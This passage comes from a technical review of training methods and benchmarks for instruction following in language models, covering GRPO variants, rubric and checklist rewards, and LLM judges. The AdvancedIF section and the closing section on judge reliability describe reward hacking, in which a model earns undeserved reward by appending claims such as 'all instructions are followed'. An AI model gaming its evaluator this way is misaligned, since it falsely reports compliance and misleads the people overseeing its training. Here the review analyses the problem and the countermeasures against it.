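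Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 16,000 prompts, each with more than five constraints. They report that their method outperforms existing methods and uses less computation, and that small models trained this way can match leading models on instruction-following tests.

The method is still biased towards what the model can already do, because the shortened prompts keep the constraints it met, which will often be the easy ones. When the model fails a hard constraint, training marks its answer as wrong under the full prompt but doesn't provide a correct one. The model still has to produce a correct answer by chance before it can get the full reward.

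### Adding a fixed reference point to GRPO

Even with partial credit, GRPO still gets no training signal if all eight answers meet four of the six constraints, because their rewards are equal. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems with comparing answers only within a group. A group whose answers meet one or two constraints can get the same advantages as a group whose answers meet five or six, although the first group is much worse. GRPO can also exaggerate small differences. If seven answers meet four constraints and the eighth meets five, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had met all six and the others none.

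Their method therefore adds a second advantage, which compares each answer with a fixed standard of meeting half the constraints. For an answer that earns a share $r_i$ of the credit on a prompt with $C$ constraints, it is

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i - 0.5)$$

With six constraints, this gives +2.45 for meeting all of them, 0 for meeting three and −2.45 for meeting none. The method then limits the size of both advantages and weights negative ones more heavily. It combines the two, with 80% of the weight on the ordinary GRPO advantage. It also samples the answers at different temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are, to make identical rewards less common.

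Under the fixed standard, when all eight answers meet four of six constraints, each gets a combined advantage of about +0.14, so training reinforces them even though they break two constraints. The team also tried a higher standard that rose during training, but the model moved far from its starting point and earned lower rewards.

The table shows the share of prompts for which the two models tested met every constraint. Training used eight sampled answers per prompt. The team's own test has 500 prompts, each with several constraints.

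| All constraints met | Gemma-2-2B: IFEval | Gemma-2-2B: own test | Gemma-2-2B: FollowBench | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B: own test | Llama-3.2-3B: FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.1% | 18.8% | 52.9% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 59.8% |
| GRPO with partial credit | 62.4% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 58.5% | 24.8% | 58.9% |
| With the fixed standard | 64.7% | 32.6% | 56.1% | 62.5% | 24.9% | 58.9% |
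| With the fixed standard and limited advantages | 64.3% | 33.4% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 25.4% | 59.2% |
| Full method, with varied temperatures | 64.1% | 32.8% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement on IFEval and on the team's own test. The additions helped Gemma more consistently than Llama, whose score on the team's own test rose by less than a point. The abstract reports a strict gain of up to 5.0% over GRPO for Llama, but the largest gain in the results tables is 4.0 points, from the fixed standard alone. The full method gained at most 2.0 points on Llama.

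With eight answers per prompt, adding only varied temperatures to ordinary GRPO raised five of the six scores, by at most 1.3 points. Adding them to the other two changes lowered all six. Varied temperatures helped more with four answers per prompt, raising Gemma's score on the team's own test from 28.6% to 30.6%. Ordinary GRPO reached 29.0% with eight answers per prompt.

The team's changes helped more on prompts with many constraints, where groups with no successes are most common. With five constraints, the version with the fixed standard and limited advantages met all of them about 20% of the time, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO.

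## Constraints that no program can check (VerIF and AdvancedIF)

A user of Chatbot Arena asked for a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted but comes to love his family. The user also wanted exactly 16 lines, a reference to the black spots on the puppy's coat, and two or more lines in which the family speaks. A program can count the poem's lines, but it can't easily tell whether the family is speaking, and a search for "black spots" would miss "spotted with black".

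Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) included this request in *WILDIFEVAL*, a dataset of requests from real users. They started with a million conversations, removed requests that were toxic, about code or not in English, and used a language model to find the 10% that most clearly contained constraints. The first version has 11,813 requests, with an average of 3.25 constraints each. A revised version from October 2025 has 7,523 requests. They also used a language model to sort the constraints into eight types.

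| Type of constraint | Example | Could a short program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Don't name the competitor's brand | If it names exact words |
| Focus | Concentrate on a policy's economic impact | No |
| Style and tone | Keep an email formal | No |
| Format and structure | Present the data in a table | Usually |
| Length | At most 150 words | If it gives a number |
| Persona | Answer as a grumpy old man | No |
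| Editing | Correct the grammar | Rarely |
| Quality | Be coherent and accurate | No |

The two most common types, "include or avoid" and "focus", both concern content. Lior and colleagues don't report what share of the constraints a program could check, and readers can't work it out from the types alone. For instance, the length category includes a request to keep sentences as short as possible, which sets no numerical limit that a program could check.

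The share of constraints that a program can check varies widely across other collections. It is about 22% in the training data for VerIF, a method that combines programs with an LLM judge, counting only length, format and keyword constraints as checkable. It is 53% in the training data that Hong and colleagues built for STAIF. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that a program could test 104 of 234 firm requirements (44%) in a set of briefs for generating ideas. None of these collections is a sample of everyday requests, but content constraints are so common in WildIFEval that the share for ordinary users is probably below half.

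### Code for word counts, a reasoning model for tone

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing ways of checking constraints. It gives each checker an instruction and two answers, and measures how often the checker picks the answer that follows the instruction better.

| Checker | Worse answer breaks only verifiable constraints | Worse answer breaks only soft constraints | All pairs |
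|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without reasoning, alone | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the low figures probably mean that ties counted as errors. Code that checks only the word count, for example, gives the same score to two answers that differ only in tone. QwQ-32B did worst on keywords and length, which code can check easily.

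The team then built a training set of 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints. They took existing answers and had a language model describe constraints, such as style, that each answer already met. This avoids most impossible combinations, because each set of constraints has at least one answer known to satisfy it. Scripts produced the length constraints from the answers' lengths, since language models are unreliable at this.

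During training, code checks the constraints on length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B checks all the others in one pass. The reward is

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{code}} + v_{\text{judge}}}{2}$$

where each $v$ is 1 if the answer meets every constraint of that kind and 0 otherwise. Take the request for a three-bullet summary for ten-year-olds in at most 100 words, without "however". A child-friendly summary of 130 words earns 0.5, and so does a 96-word summary in academic prose.

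Training the SFT version of Tülu 3 with GRPO on this reward raised its IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%. On CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types, the share of instructions followed in full rose from 63.0% to 72.0%. The team then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed.

| Reward for Tülu 3 8B after SFT | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4% | 63.0% |
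| Code for verifiable constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, verifiable ones ignored | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Code for verifiable constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Full method with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge | 76.9% | 71.0% |

The judge made the larger difference. Without it, the model ended up worse on CFBench than before training and gained only 6.3 points on IFEval. Training on soft constraints alone did slightly better on IFEval than training with code alone, even though every constraint in that test is verifiable. One likely reason is that only about a fifth of the training constraints were verifiable, so training with code alone had few constraints to learn from. The result doesn't show that judges are better than code at teaching word limits.

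Checking constraints with code helped mainly on IFEval, where adding it to the judge's checks of soft constraints raised the score from 76.2% to 84.5%. When QwQ-32B checked the verifiable constraints instead, the score was 81.7%. The gap between that and the score with code is only about 15 of IFEval's 541 prompts. Peng and colleagues write that removing any part of the method lowers performance, but the model scored a point higher on CFBench without code. That difference is probably noise, and it doesn't show that code helps on CFBench.

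Using a judge may also have preserved answer quality. On AlpacaEval, the Tülu model rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, while a reasoning model with the same training fell from 16.6% to 15.5%. Pyatkin and colleagues' model got much worse on the same test after training with only code checks, but it had already been through DPO and started from a higher score.

Running QwQ-32B as the judge took eight GPUs and about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. To speed this up, VerIF trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgments. The smaller judge needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch. A Tülu model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval and 70.0% on CFBench.

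### Rubrics written by people

VerIF's judge receives the constraints as a list and gives one verdict on all the soft ones. A rubric instead breaks the request into separate yes-or-no questions. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics for 1,645 conversations. One rubric, for a request about hiking in the Ozarks, has seven criteria, including whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest and replaces two trails from the previous answer.

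The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so benchmark scores understate how well models handle ordinary requests. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer passes only if it meets them all. Some conversations test whether a model follows instructions from earlier turns, and others test whether it follows a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions.

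| | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 402 | 736 | 507 | |
| Criteria per conversation | 7.4 | 6.1 | 9.8 | |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick after rubric training | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |

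The last row shows the result of RIFL, the team's training method. Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so the team trained one copy of Llama 4 Maverick to write them. They trained a second copy, the rubric verifier, to apply them. It learned first from about 5,000 prompts with experts' verdicts and explanations, then through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for agreeing with the experts. The verifier supplies the reward when RIFL trains the main model.

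The main model earns a reward of 1 if its response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues report that this worked better than rewarding the share of criteria met (58.1% against 53.6% on average). They suggest that partial credit lets a model neglect some criteria and adds noise from errors in grading individual ones. It may also have helped that Llama 4 Maverick was already fairly capable, so it probably had few prompts on which every sampled answer failed.

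The published scores for this comparison contain at least one error. For a reward halfway between the two, the results table lists an average of 55.7%, but the three category scores average 52.8%. The partial-credit model scored 49.8% on complex single requests, well below the untrained model. It scored 64.4% on instructions from earlier turns, well above every other version. These two scores may have been swapped, which would leave the average unchanged.

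RIFL's gains were smaller on outside tests. The model improved from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a gain of about eight of its 273 conversations, and from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, where there was little room to improve. Surge AI supplied all of AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics, the training prompts and the experts' verdicts, so some of the 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF may come from learning what Surge's annotators typically ask for. CALIF, which uses no judge in training, also raised scores on AdvancedIF.

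Early in the project, the model learned to get undeserved high rewards from the judge by adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. He et al. responded by adding two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer contain no odd artifacts, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and that its last sentence be complete.

They write that this fully solved the problem and that their trained verifier was harder to fool than an untrained one. They support this by comparing example answers, but they don't report how often the model cheated before and after. The new criteria also target only the tricks the team had noticed. Trap prompts like those of Guo and colleagues would have given a separate measure.

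### Checklists and separate training stages

Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, which Viswanathan and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses separate criteria written for each instruction. Hong and colleagues describe it as combining scores from an LLM judge and from programs into one detailed reward. Like VerIF, it therefore uses both kinds of checks, but it scores the criteria individually. He and colleagues group it with methods that mainly use checklists to create preference data, whereas RIFL uses the rubric directly as the reward.

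Hong and colleagues argue against a combined reward because soft and verifiable constraints need different signals. An answer can meet a soft constraint, such as being encouraging, to a greater or lesser degree, but it either meets a verifiable one, such as being valid JSON, or doesn't. STAIF therefore trains on soft constraints first, using a version of DPO, and then on verifiable ones, using GRPO and code that checks them.

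In the soft stage, a language model writes a good answer to the full instruction and several bad answers to altered copies of it. Some copies leave out a soft constraint and others reverse it. For the summary for ten-year-olds, one bad answer might come from a prompt that doesn't mention the readers and another from a prompt that asks for a text for specialists. The probability of preferring the good answer $y^+$ to all $n$ bad ones is

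$$P = \frac{e^{r(x, y^+)}}{e^{r(x, y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r(x, y_i^-)}}$$

where $r$ is DPO's implicit reward, based on how much more likely each answer has become since training began. If the good answer leads by one point, $P$ is 73% with one bad answer and 48% with three. With more bad answers, the same lead leaves a larger loss, so the model has to learn more of what separates the good answer from the rest.

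This stage doesn't need a judge to score the model's own answers during training, because the altered prompts determine which answers count as bad. The labels can still be wrong. For example, a model might write a simple summary even when the altered prompt doesn't mention children, and training would then treat a suitable answer as bad. Reversing the constraint makes this error less likely than removing it.

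After both stages, the Tülu 3 model did about as well on IFEval as Gemini 2.5. Hong and colleagues report that each stage contributed to the results. The order of the stages carries some risk, though, because the second stage doesn't reward tone or content. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, training with code alone lowered the CFBench score from 63.0% to 59.0%. Researchers could check whether STAIF has the same problem by measuring compliance with soft constraints just before and after the second stage.

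### Professional prompts with interdependent requirements

Most of the constraints so far can be checked one at a time, but requirements at work often depend on one another. Surge AI built ComplexConstraints to test how models handle such requirements, with 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria based on tasks from jobs such as teaching and restaurant management. In one prompt, an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule that accounts for days off, language skills, religious rules about preparing pork, and extra cover when new employees are in training. Moving one person can break a rule on another shift.

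Surge reports that the top models score under 40%, as graded by an LLM judge. This is probably the share of prompts on which a model meets every criterion, because an untrained 4-billion-parameter model already met 57.9% of individual criteria on similar held-out prompts. With about 21 criteria per prompt, a model would need to meet each one about 96% of the time to pass 40% of prompts, if failures were independent. They probably aren't, since an early mistake in a budget or schedule can cause several later ones.

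Surge, which helped build AdvancedIF, sells data to AI developers, so it benefits if a benchmark suggests that models need more training data of this kind. It now says that leading models have largely mastered the simple, independent constraints in AdvancedIF.

An older benchmark, *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), also found that conditional rules are difficult. Its 707 instructions come from real applications in which models act as agents. GPT-4o met 58.0% of the constraints stated plainly but only 35.1% of those that applied under certain conditions, and all 14 other models also did worse on the conditional ones.

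Training can improve performance on interdependent requirements. Surge trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 similar examples, with a judge supplying the reward. The share of criteria it met on the held-out set rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same share as Qwen3-235B, which is roughly 60 times larger. Before training, the small model answered one scheduling task by writing "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. Afterwards, it produced a full schedule and flagged only the shifts that were impossible to staff.

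The same training raised the model's score from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. It improved results on multi-turn conversations even though every training example had only one turn. These gains are better evidence of a general skill than the held-out result, although Surge also wrote AdvancedIF's prompts.

### How far the judge can be trusted

All of these soft-constraint scores depend on a judge, and the available comparisons show only moderate agreement between judges and people. Lior and colleagues compared the judge in the first version of WildIFEval with human annotators on 20 answers, and the judge and annotators agreed on 15. With such a small sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%.

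He and colleagues had a larger set of human verdicts on individual criteria. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

| Judge | F1 against human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| Llama 4 Maverick after SFT | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick after SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
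| o3-mini | 0.723 |

o3-mini grades AdvancedIF, and an F1 score of 0.72 leaves room for many errors, although F1 is not a rate of agreement. Human raters also disagreed in more than 20% of cases in early evaluations of instruction following, according to *DIALEVAL* (2026).

A judge's small errors matter more when an answer must meet every criterion. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets. A perfect model would then pass only about 86% of AdvancedIF's complex single requests, close to GPT-5's 86.9%. On ComplexConstraints, it would pass about 66%. A 2% error rate therefore couldn't explain scores below 40% on its own, but it would make it hard to tell a very good model from a perfect one. If the judge instead passed criteria that an answer breaks, scores would rise.

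Real error rates may be higher than 2%. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, a program found failures in 0.5% of its checks on numerical requirements, while the LLM judge marked 3.9% as stretched or violated. Part of the difference may come from requirements that were stretched but still within the limit. The result still suggests that judges can be too strict as well as too lenient.

Judges' bias toward longer answers is also a concern, because a longer answer has more chances to mention what a criterion asks for. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested judges on ranking several answers to the same instruction, which is closer to what training requires than picking the better of two. It found significant deficiencies in current judge models.

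When a judge supplies the reward, the effect of its errors depends on whether the model can cause them. Consider a single criterion. Let $s$ be 1 if the answer really meets it and 0 if not, let $f$ be the chance that the judge passes a bad answer, and let $m$ be the chance that it fails a good one. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = f + s\,(1 - m - f)$$

If both error rates are 15%, a good answer gets an average reward of 0.85 and a bad one gets 0.15. Random errors like these slow training, but good answers still get more reward. If adding the sentence "all instructions are followed" raises $f$, the rate at which bad answers pass, to 85%, then a bad answer with that sentence gets the same average reward as a good one without it. The sentence is also much easier to write than a compliant answer.

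A judge's F1 score on a fixed set of answers is a poor measure of this risk, because those answers don't come from a model that has learned the judge's weaknesses. Peng and colleagues found that the reward rose more when QwQ-32B checked all the constraints than with code alone, perhaps because a judge is easier to exploit. But the two rewards cover different constraints, so the soft ones may also have been easier to learn.

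Giving the judge less to do would reduce the risk. Some checks in AGENTIF use both a language model and a program. If an abstract has to contain at least 100 words, the model finds the abstract and the program counts the words. The same approach would work for the number of hikes in the Ozarks answer or the total in an office budget. Tone and suitability for children would still need a judge. Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one, IF-CRITIC, on checklists of constraints, and report that it evaluates answers better than o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Having people regrade a sample of answers throughout training would show whether such a judge stays accurate as the model being trained adapts to it.
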